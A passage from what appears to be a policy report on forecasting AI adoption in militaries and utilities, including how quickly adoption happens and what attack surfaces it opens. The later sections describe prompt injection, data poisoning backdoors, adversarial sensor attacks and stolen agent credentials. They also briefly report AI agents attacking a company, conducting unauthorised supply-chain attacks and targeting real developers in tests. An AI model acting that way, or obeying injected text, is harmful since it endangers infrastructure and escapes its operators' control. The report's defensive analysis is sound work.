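The class also leaves out technologies that never reached routine use. For example, the US Army cancelled most of its Future Combat Systems programme, a network of new vehicles, sensors and robots, in 2009 after spending billions of dollars. Adding three such failures to the seven successes would lower the estimate for the pump controller from 22% to 17% (two in 12).

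The past cases may also be too different from the new one. The chatbots took two years because they ran on computers and networks that the Pentagon already had, and they only gave people information. The grid sensors took 26 years because somebody had to buy and install each one. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across US manufacturing, but Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will take as long, since software can spread almost instantly through cloud services. However, an AI pump controller also needs physical valves and sensors. For a waterworks that already has remotely controlled pumps, the shorter times are probably the better guide.

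### Pipeline tracking

When large organisations adopt something important, they almost always leave evidence, such as funding requests, contracts, security approvals, and hiring or training. A forecaster can list the stages a system must pass, record when each happens, and use earlier systems to estimate how long each stage takes and how many candidates drop out.

Budgets give the longest warning. The Pentagon has requested almost $30 billion for fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and other computing infrastructure, DefenseScoop reported in June. Michael explained that secret and top secret work needs a separate, isolated cloud, so this money may be an early sign of AI use on classified networks. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department does not have enough computing capacity. However, Congress still has to grant the money and contractors have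 to build the machines before the department can use them.

Contracts can show how deeply AI is being integrated, which user counts cannot. The Army's Project Griffin seeks agents that detect malicious activity on its networks and respond to it autonomously. MeriTalk reported in October that the Army had received more than 100 submissions, narrowed them to 10 companies and expected to make awards to two. Counting each submission as a future system would therefore have produced an overestimate of at least fiftyfold, and even the winning systems may never enter regular use.

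Security approvals show where an AI system may be used. The Pentagon's version of Gemini is approved for sensitive but unclassified information (Impact Level 5 on the department's cloud security scale). Secret information requires Level 6, so a Level 6 approval for a chatbot would be a useful indicator of which forecast is on track.

The department can also withdraw approval. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused in February 2026 to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (Business Today, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, and that an October agreement gives civilian agencies and state and local governments a discount on Claude. By Anthropic's unverified count,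 weekly users of its government product have grown about eightfold since February. A forecaster who followed only the military pipeline or only the civilian one would have misjudged the other.

Staffing is the hardest of these traces to interpret. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April. The GAO argues that more staff would help the department adopt AI faster. That may be right if units wait for the office's advice. If they go ahead without it, integration continues with less checking, and the vacancies are a sign of growing vulnerability.

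Official schedules are usually too optimistic. In mid-June OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would reach GenAI.mil in July. It arrived on August 31, a month late, even though the supplier itself had made the forecast only weeks ahead. Pipeline tracking also misses some AI, such as a model that a supplier adds to a controller through a software update. The method works best one to three years ahead, because many of the systems that will matter after that have no budget line yet.

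### Decomposition

Some events are easier to estimate in parts. For the pump controller to run alone by the end of 2030, it must be good enough, the people responsible for safety must approve it, the company must buy it, and the staff must put it into service. The forecaster estimates the probability of each step, assuming that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies:

0.9 (capable) × 0.5 (approved) × 0.6 (bought) × 0.7 (deployed) = 0.19

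Estimating each factor separately helps forecasters find where they disagree. Two people who give 19% and 4% for the whole event may find that they differ only on approval, which one puts at 0.5 and the other at 0.1. They can then ask a regulator. But the method is fragile. In this example, one bad estimate changes the answer fivefold, however carefully the forecaster chose the other three.

Correlation between steps is harder to notice when it comes from a shared cause. Suppose there is an even chance that the company's board is determined to automate. The probabilities of approval, purchase and deployment are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95 if the board is determined, and 0.1, 0.25 and 0.45 if it is reluctant. Averaged over the two kinds of board, they are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so someone who considered each step separately would arrive at the same figures as above and answer 19%.

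But the steps tend to succeed or fail together. A determined board gets through all three with a probability of 81%, and a reluctant one with a probability of about 1%. The average is 41%, and multiplying by 0.9 for capability gives 37%, almost twice the first answer. Multiplying the steps would have worked if the forecaster had used the probability of a purchase at a company that has just approved the controller, instead of the probability of a purchase in general.

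Decomposition can also give too low an estimate because it follows only one route. If there is a separate 10% chance that the supplier will add the same function to equipment the company already owns, the chance that at least one route succeeds rises from 19% to 27%. Listing more steps makes the underestimate worse, since each one lowers the product of the probabilities while the alternative routes are still left out.

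### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

When data are scarce, a forecaster can ask a panel of experts. Typically, each member gives an estimate privately, reads the others' reasons, and then revises. The organiser usually reports the median, because one extreme answer can shift an average a lot. If five water engineers give the pump controller 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the average is 21% but the median is 10%. The fifth engineer may be unreliable, or she may be the only one who has seen the prototype, so her reasons are worth checking before anyone discards her answer.

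The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the choice of experts. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two events are not identical, but a 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how the survey framed them. Experts also disagree widely about the same event. In a 2025 panel, one quarter of them gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, while another quarter gave 30%.

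Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold let anyone make predictions, and reward accuracy with points or, on some markets, money. They respond to news faster than annual surveys do. According to Sarma and colleagues, they have a good record on precise, short-term questions but struggle when the answer is decades away, so they should be better suited to questions about integration over the next one to five years. A platform has to define an event narrowly enough to judge whether it happened, and the defined event may be easier to achieve than the one people care about. On questions that few people trade, a participant with a stake in AI companies could move the price.

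The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which also asked the Millennium Prize question, expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. This question is unusually good for forecasting integration because AI acts alone on every trip it counts. The forecast implies that the share will double about once a year for six years, which anyone can check against the taxi companies' reports as they come out. The panel also expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4%, though that figure would cover everything from correcting an email to running an unsupervised agent.

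Public forecasting questions about how much control armed forces or utilities will give to AI seem much rarer, perhaps because the outcomes are so often secret. A ministry or a utility could instead run a private panel. Procurement staff and shift supervisors might be the best-placed members, because they know which systems are about to arrive. AI researchers would be useful mainly for questions about capability.

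### Scenarios and backcasting

A scenario describes one way events could unfold. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published an unusually detailed account of how it built scenarios about advanced AI. Its team began with 25 factors that could alter important policy decisions and cut them to nine that were as independent as possible. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can reliably do well-defined tasks of more than five steps. Nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about 10 scenarios.

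The resulting scenarios have no probabilities attached, and counting them cannot supply any. For example, the team left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It explains that it did this because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the peaceful version is unlikely. If eight of 10 published scenarios contain a disaster, that may reflect what the writers wanted to discuss.

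The choice of factors also depends on the purpose. The Centre dropped rapid uptake of AI, defined as more than a billion weekly users, from its factors because it regarded uptake as a consequence of the others. A study of integration would focus on uptake. Its factors might be whether chatbots have reached secret networks, whether crews still practise manual control, and whether most utilities share one supplier. These three yes-or-no factors give only eight combinations, few enough to examine them all.

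Backcasting starts with a specified future and works backwards through the steps needed to reach it. In one such future, the water company's software changes pump settings in December 2030 without anyone confirming them. The company must have rewritten its operating procedures some months earlier. Before that, the software probably spent a year making recommendations while operators compared them with their own settings. That trial would have needed a purchase, a safety assessment and a budget line, which puts the budget line in about 2028. Each step is an indicator with an approximate date. If 2029 begins with no budget and no trial, people who disagreed about how likely this future was can still agree that it is running late.

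Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts mainly to structure scenarios and prepare for several futures, rather than as single numbers to plan around. This seems sensible for AGI, where most current forecasts have not yet reached their dates. It is less convincing for a waterworks deciding whether to keep paying a night crew who can set the pumps by hand, because that decision depends heavily on how likely the company is to need them. They are more persuasive when they argue that forecasts should be conditional, for example by giving one probability if the regulator approves and another if it does not.

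### Choosing and combining methods

| Question | Method | What it produces | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people will have used a tool by a given date? | Diffusion curve | A number of users | Wrong ceiling |
| How long does this kind of technology usually take? | Reference class | A range of years | Poorly matched cases and missing failures |
| What will arrive in the next one to three years? | Pipeline tracking | A dated list of likely systems | Delays, cancellations and unannounced updates |
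| Will one organisation let AI do a particular task? | Decomposition | A probability | Hidden correlations and missing routes |
| Will a precisely defined event happen, when data are scarce? | Panel or platform | A probability | Wording and the choice of participants |
| What should an organisation prepare for and watch? | Scenarios and backcasting | Indicators | Mistaking a vivid story for a likely one |

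For the pump controller, the reference class gave 22%, the decomposition 37% after allowing for the board, and the imaginary panel 10%, for an average of 23%. Averaging helps because the methods have different weaknesses, but it helps less than it appears to if one person chose the past cases, estimated the factors and picked the panel. It is better for different people to do each part and compare results only at the end. The range from 10% to 37% matters as much as the average, and publishing 23% without it overstates what the forecaster knows.

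The forecaster can then use backcasting and pipeline tracking to decide when to change the probability. Suppose that in 2028 the company announces that the controller works and has safety approval. Two steps remain, and if they are independent of approval, the probability is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. But approval is also evidence that the board is determined, and in the version with two kinds of board, this raises the probability to 82%. The forecaster should therefore write down which version she believes before the news arrives, because afterwards she will be tempted to choose the one that makes her earlier forecast look better.

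## What speeds integration up, and what holds it back?

Some researchers expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous, no matter how good the models become. Others expect rivalry between states, orders from leaders and the flexibility of new models to overcome the usual delays. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI is spreading quickly through office work and military analysis, but slowly through most machinery that could hurt someone.

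### Why dangerous work changes slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and organisations then change how they work to use those products. They argue that a breakthrough can speed up the inventing overnight, but not the building or the reorganising. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that their view would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves.

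They give safety as a major reason for the delay. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on simple statistics that are decades old. Complex models are hard to test. For example, the medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting infections that doctors had already noticed. A pump controller could fail in the same way if its training records included adjustments that operators made after spotting a leak.

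AI also learns more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through practice too, but this took more than two decades because companies could expand road testing only as far as safety allowed. Much of what operators know is unwritten, so software that works at one plant may have to learn from scratch how the next one runs.

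Old equipment and liability add to the delay. Industrial controllers often stay in service for 20 years, and many cannot run a model or export the data it needs. If new software causes a street to flood, the water company will probably face the claims, even if a supplier wrote the code.

### Adoption-capacity theory

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how quickly armed forces adopt a new technology depends on whether they have the money to buy or build it and can change how they recruit, train or operate. Expensive technologies favour rich countries, while those that require major changes of this kind can favour newcomers, because established forces have more to lose.

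The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first used its planes mainly as spotters for battleships, on which its admirals had built their careers. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields.

Horowitz (2018) applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He argued that Project Maven was relatively easy to adopt because software that sorts drone video threatens no high-status job, but he blamed bureaucratic resistance for the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier autonomously. He also expected technologies with a commercial market to spread faster than purely military ones, and software to spread more easily than hardware. Today's language models are commercial software, so on his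 account they should spread quickly until using them requires a military to reorganise.

The theory is hard to use for forecasting because nobody has a good way to measure an organisation's capacity for change before it tries to change. In work on terrorist groups, Horowitz used a group's age as a sign of rigidity, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argue that size is a better sign. A forecaster can partly avoid the problem by asking whose job or budget is at stake. For example, software that forecasts water demand replaces a spreadsheet, while software that sets the pumps takes over much of the night operator's work.

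A military can officially adopt a technology while some of its units resist using it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes how the US Army paired drones with Apache helicopters in Iraq in 2006. The commander of the brigade involved said this raised mission success from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with a drone called the Shadow, but treated it as a gadget for helicopter pilots instead of finding new ways to fight with it. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, yet the Army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler served in a squadron that won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing.

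### The case for speed

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". In his memorandum, which the Department of War (2026) calls its AI strategy, he describes military AI as a race and argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they saw no rush by governments to adopt AI haphazardly. The order does not refute them, because their essay excluded military AI, but it shows that this was a large omission.

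Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects", including a network of AI agents for managing battles, a programme meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years", and GenAI.mil. Each had six months to give a first demonstration with its intended users. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. Offices that refuse a data request from the chief digital and AI office have seven days to justify the refusal, and exercises that do not use AI meaningfully face a budget review.

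Future funding will depend mainly on figures for how much people use each system and how it affects missions. This should increase use, but it also gives commanders a reason to inflate the figures, so user counts may become even less reliable.

Rivalry can speed up adoption even when the benefits are doubtful. In one of Kunertova's scenarios for NATO, leaders overestimate what AI will soon do for them, and countries race for advantages that do not exist.

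General-purpose models also remove some of the work of integration, since they can often start a new task from written instructions and access to the right files, without new training. Steckler cites an official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, who said computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. These figures measure speed and do not show how many targets were correct.

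AI can also help install AI, for example by writing the code that connects a model to an old database. How much time this saves depends on what else the project involves. Suppose an office assistant takes five months to introduce, including three to connect software. A pump controller takes 36 months, including six to connect software and the rest for purchasing, trials and safety approval. If AI cuts the connecting work by 80%, the office project shrinks by almost half, to 2.6 months, but the pump project still takes about 31 months.

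### Targets and delivery

Hegseth's deadlines make it possible to compare the order with what followed.

| Target in the January memorandum | Deadline | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI models for three million staff at all classification levels | First demonstration by July 9 | Unclassified service open since December 2025; in September an official still spoke of the wider classified rollout as a plan |
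| Latest models in use | Within 30 days of public release | ChatGPT took more than six months from announcement to launch on GenAI.mil |
| AI contracts that allow "any lawful use" | July 8 | The dispute with Anthropic over its limits kept Claude off GenAI.mil |
| Plans for hiring AI specialists | March 10 | Special hiring programmes ordered, but none public when Americans for Responsible Innovation checked |

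A supplier's first connection to the portal should take longer than later updates, so the ChatGPT delay is not quite a fair test of the 30-day target. The hiring evidence comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, and the department may have unpublished plans. According to Steckler, the department also lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025, which left fewer people to check and buy systems. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that this was the department's third such strategy in about four years, so an ambitious order is weak evidence that the department will deliver.

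Purchases of drones and weapons vary much more in speed. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator initiative to field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. The Navy awarded a contract for the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012, and it flew a year later, but testing and development kept it out of operations until 2019. The missile defence system THAAD took 16 years from contract to fielding. By contrast, LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, was flying in combat less than a year after its contract was awarded in summer 2025.

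LUCAS benefited from copying an Iranian drone and is simple enough for a very small company to make. Steckler chose these cases to illustrate barriers and ways around them, so they are not a fair sample. Adding LUCAS, Fire Scout and THAAD to the seven technologies in the pump controller's reference class raises its estimate only from 22% to 25%.

### Laws and withheld models

Hegseth's board cannot waive laws, and US law requires realistic field tests before forces use weapons in combat. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that binding provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2026 apply alongside the order to move fast. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing takes up 21% of development spending on fixed-wing aircraft and 15% on guided weapons.

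Narayanan and Kapoor cite the European Union's AI Act as something that slows integration into civil infrastructure. The act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such AI will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on July 27 and postponed them. They now begin on December 2, 2027, for infrastructure uses and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as lifts that already have their own EU safety rules.

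The postponement weakens one restraint on integration before anyone could see how well it worked. It may also encourage some operators to install systems before the duties begin, because the act largely exempts systems already in service by then unless their design changes significantly. A cluster of installations in late 2027 would suggest this is happening. But waterworks operators are probably cautious mostly for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most high-risk sectors already have strict rules that apply whether or not a system uses AI. The act does not cover purely military systems.

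AI developers have also slowed themselves down. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Pentagon can still meet its 30-day target despite such delays, because the 30 days begin only when a model is publicly released.

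Such pauses probably matter little to a utility whose controller project takes three years. They matter more to offices that can adopt a new model within weeks, and to security teams that want the strongest tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, withholding a model delays wider access to its abilities by only months.

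### Operators with few staff

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly four in five serve 3,300 people or fewer. Many of these small systems have only a handful of staff, whose duties include reading meters and repairing pipes. Sector-wide averages are a poor guide to these systems.

Suppose a utility wants to test a pump controller for a year by comparing its suggestions with operators' own settings, and the comparison takes an hour a day. At a large utility with 100 operators, each working 1,800 hours a year, this would take 0.2% of the operators' time. In a town with three operators, it would take almost 7%, and the town might have nobody who could tell whether a strange suggestion was a mistake or an improvement.

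This makes small utilities slow to run their own AI projects, but they have the strongest reason to let software act alone. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four full-time staff, so a town with three operators cannot do it. If its supplier offers a controller that runs the pumps overnight, or adds one in an update, the town may go from no AI to unsupervised AI in one step. Small operators are therefore likely to adopt AI later on average, but a few are likely to integrate it more deeply and with less testing than large companies do.

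Slow adoption also leaves small operators exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers can use AI to cause harm without first going through slow organisational change. They count power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended systems, and want public investment in testing them. Developers that give their best security tools only to selected organisations could leave small operators further behind, unless those organisations share what they find.

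### Where both sides are right

Offices adopt AI quickly because a draft is easy to discard and few people need to approve it, while control rooms adopt it slowly because a bad setting can damage equipment or make people ill. If this explanation is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption holds for waterworks, and Hegseth's strategy of rapid adoption can succeed in the Pentagon's offices.

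Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through high-consequence work, but the military targeting system Maven spread to every US combatant command, even though few tasks have graver consequences than choosing what to bomb. This is probably because a person still makes the final decision, so commanders can treat the software as an aid instead of a weapon that needs its own proof of safety. If so, how much adoption slows depends more on how deeply the AI is integrated than on how much harm a mistake could do. AI that only recommends could then spread quickly through very dangerous work, and safety would depend on how carefully people check its recommendations.

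Some machinery is also an exception, including phone masts, where mistakes are easy to reverse. The LUCAS drone flies one-way missions, so its buyers can accept losses that would end a crewed aircraft programme. For equipment, the consequences of a failure seem to predict the pace of integration better than whether the software controls something physical.

A forecaster can use these distinctions to split the pump question in two. Software that recommends settings needs little new equipment and leaves the operator in charge, so it could plausibly reach many large utilities by 2030. Software that acts alone has to overcome every barrier and will probably reach large utilities years later.

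### What a war or a major incident would change

A limited war seems to speed up the uses of AI that are quick to adopt but does little for those that are slow to adopt. Steckler argues that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of US air strikes on Iran but did not change how American forces fight. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that armed forces will next adopt AI agents for work such as logistics, maintenance and offensive cyber operations, most of which requires no new weapons.

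A war for national survival would remove more of the barriers. Ukrainian leaders at first resisted small piloted drones, and later drones guided by fibre-optic cable, as too low-tech, but they gave way to demand from the front line. Steckler expects a major war with China to bring the United States money, faster reviews and a greater willingness to take risks, but not enough factories. Chinese drones make up 90% of the US commercial market, and American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earths. Urgency would not remove the technical limits either. Object-detection models small enough to run on a drone perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

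War could speed up or slow down AI adoption by civil operators. A utility that loses staff to the army may automate more, while one that fears sabotage may disconnect its controllers from outside suppliers. The response probably depends on whether the utility still has people who can run the plant by hand.

Major incidents tend to slow adoption, but the effect can be narrow. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading seems to have contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices, regulators added rules that halt trading during sharp falls but did not ban automated trading. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service the following year, but Cruise's rival Waymo kept growing. Nuclear accidents had a much broader effect, as public opposition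 held back the whole industry in many countries.

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a company's reputation suffers faster when harm is easy to trace to its product, as with a car crash, than when the cause is disputed, as with social media. If an AI flooded a town, other waterworks would therefore probably adopt AI more slowly. Thousands of small AI errors in office documents, however, might never be recognized as an incident.

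A forecaster can include such events by making conditional estimates. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious AI accident at a waterworks before the end of 2030, and that it would cut the pump controller's chance of running alone to 8%. If the overall estimate is 23%, the chance without an accident must be about 29%, since 0.3 × 8% plus 0.7 × 29% is about 23%. The forecaster should cut her estimate to 8% if the accident happens, and raise it gradually toward 29% as each year passes without one, provided nothing else has changed.

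## What new openings does integrated AI give to attackers?

An attacker usually has to break into the computer or find a flaw in the code to make an ordinary program misbehave. An AI system's behavior also depends on what it learned in training and on its current input, and outsiders can often influence both. For example, someone who cannot get through a water company's firewall may still be able to get text into the input of the company's AI.

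### Inputs crafted to be misread

An image model recognises a truck by statistical patterns that may have little to do with what a person would notice. An attacker who changes what the sensor picks up, perhaps by putting a printed pattern on the truck, can sometimes make the model misidentify the truck or miss it. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial input. The attacker needs no access to the defender's computers, although a stolen copy of the model makes it easier to practise the attack.

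Many self-driving vehicles use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Kunertova's NATO study cites a 2025 experiment in which Sato and colleagues used a second laser to erase an obstacle from a moving car's lidar picture. At 60 km/h, this worked at least 96% of the time until the car was within braking distance of the obstacle. Attacks can be less reliable against finished products. Also in 2025, another team tested published attacks on the traffic-sign readers of cars already on sale. Some attacks worked every time against one function of one system, but overall success rates were much lower than the original studies had suggested.

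When a person checks every alert, an attacker gains little by making the software detect a vehicle that isn't there. Hiding a real vehicle is more dangerous, because there is no alert to check. This can work even against AI that only informs people, if analysts have stopped looking through the raw images. The best defence is probably a second sensor of a different kind, since the attacker then has to fool both. It also helps if people regularly check images in which the software found nothing.

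### Corrupted training data

An attacker who can change the data a model learns from can train it to make mistakes, a technique called data poisoning. The mistakes may be general, or they may appear only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Alice Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, warns that a poisoned military model could identify friendly forces as hostile.

Poisoning a model's training data may take less data than people assumed. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's AI Security Institute trained language models of four sizes on text that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The models were small by current standards and the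 gibberish was harmless, so the number may not hold for larger models or more damaging behaviour.

A pump controller learns mostly from its own plant's records, so an attacker would need to alter those records or the supplier's. Anyone with that much access could probably do damage more directly, but poisoning the data is attractive because the effect can outlast the break-in and show up months later, when the controller is running the pumps alone. Operators can record where each batch of data came from, test the model on data that someone else collected, and keep an older version to return to. None of these measures will reliably reveal planted behavior if the testers don't know what triggers it.

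### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it has to read as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions that appear in the documents. An attacker therefore only needs to control some text that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a log, to insert instructions that the agent may follow. This attack is called prompt injection.

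In a public competition in 2025, participants tried 1.8 million times to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic settings. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3%, succeeded. Most agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, so a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Later that year, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, most of which had seemed almost perfect in their developers' tests. The researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Newer models may resist such attacks better.

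It seems safer to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the agent can do afterwards. A Google DeepMind team built CaMeL, a system in which one model plans the task from the user's request alone, so text in a document cannot add steps to the plan. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

Prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent can change records or equipment, but an assistant that only informs people can still leak what it reads. In 2025, security researchers found that a single email could make Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, send out company data without anyone clicking a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

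### Tampered models and software

Few organisations build their AI from scratch. They download models and combine them with hundreds of pieces of other people's software, and an attacker who controls any one of these can hide something harmful in it. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, US Cyber Command's chief AI officer, wants systems that could run even an open-source Chinese model if operators asked for one. This would make the command less dependent on any one supplier but give it more sources to check. Inspecting a model's billions of parameters will not show whether someone has trained it to misbehave.

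AI that writes code gives attackers another opening. In a study presented in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and found that almost 20% of the software packages the models recommended did not exist. An attacker could publish a harmful package under one of the invented names and wait for someone to install it. Models have improved since then and probably invent fewer names. Models can also carry out supply-chain attacks themselves, and AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had done so without authorisation in simulations.

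A tampered package runs with whatever permissions its computer has, even if the AI on that computer only writes summaries, so an operator cannot limit this danger just by keeping integration shallow. A list of approved components helps, as do digital signatures, which show that nobody has altered a file since its supplier signed it. But if the attacker has broken into the supplier, the harmful file will have a genuine signature.

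### Stolen access rights

An agent needs passwords or digital keys to use other systems. An attacker who steals them can bypass the AI and use the agent's access directly. In August 2025, attackers stole the keys that Drift, an AI chat service for sales teams, used to reach its clients' customer records. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations might have been affected.

The potential damage depends on what the keys allow, which may be far more than the agent's job requires. If a summarising tool has an administrator's password, stealing its credentials is as useful as stealing the administrator's. Each agent should therefore have its own account with narrow rights and keys that expire quickly. Such limits also help when no attacker is involved, as when Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real software developers during an AISI test (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers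 in UK cyber test*).

The US Army plans to use AI agents to defend its networks, but an official, Wayne Sok, warned that vulnerable agents would leave the Army more exposed than before, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). The Army is asking suppliers for a complete record of every action, a switch that stops pending high-level actions within seconds, and a way to undo the agents' commands. The undo function would work better for a blocked account than for a pump, because undoing a command can't reverse physical damage such as a burst water main.

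### A maintenance agent at a waterworks

Suppose a water company has an agent that reads maintenance logs and adjusts the pumps. If a contractor reports a worn valve, the agent lowers the pressure until someone replaces the valve. Contractors file their entries through a web form, and an attacker who has one contractor's password adds entries with hidden instructions to raise the pressure.

Each false entry has a 3% chance of working, roughly the rate in the 2025 competition, and the attacker files 50 over several weeks. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%. When the agent acts alone, this is also the chance of a harmful change.

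Suppose the agent may only recommend actions, operators notice nine in ten harmful recommendations, and the company switches the agent off as soon as they notice one. The attacker then succeeds only if operators miss the first harmful recommendation, which has a probability of 78% × 0.1, or about 8%. If operators only have to click to confirm, they might notice just half, and the probability rises to 39%.

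| What the agent may do | Harmful proposals that operators notice | Chance of a harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | 90% | 8% |
| Act after approval | 50% | 39% |
| Act alone | None | 78% |

The detection rates are guesses, and a tired night shift could do much worse. The company also gets this protection only if the agent's account is technically unable to change settings. Instructing the agent to leave the pumps alone would not be enough, because the attacker's text might override that instruction.

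A conventional program that rejects any pressure outside a safe range would help in all three cases, because an attacker's text can't change what it does. The attacker could still cause a poor setting, but probably not a burst pipe. In 2025, Meta proposed a broader rule that an agent without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching sensitive systems or data, and changing things or communicating with the outside. The waterworks agent has all three when it acts alone.

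### AI that helps attackers

Attackers can also use AI against organisations that don't use it themselves. AISI measures this ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that a model had completed one of these ranges for the first time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) says that Cooling Tower, the harder of AISI's two early ranges, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

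| Range and date of results | What the model faced | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | A 32-step attack on a company network, about 20 hours' work for a person | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | The same network | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 6 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | A seven-step attack on an industrial control system | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
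| Zero Energy, December 2026 | A well-protected network with no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

In April, Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office systems before it reached the industrial equipment. Its failure was therefore only weak evidence that models could not attack a plant, and a newer version got through a month later. A waterworks that keeps its pump controls well separated from its office network would at least make an attacker break into both.

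AI cyber capability has advanced faster than AISI's trend lines. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, estimates the length of task, measured in a human expert's time, that models can complete 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was 16 minutes. In February AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months, and at that rate the figure would rise from 16 minutes to eight hours only around August 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to measure a new trend, but the result shows that a forecast based on the old one was too slow.

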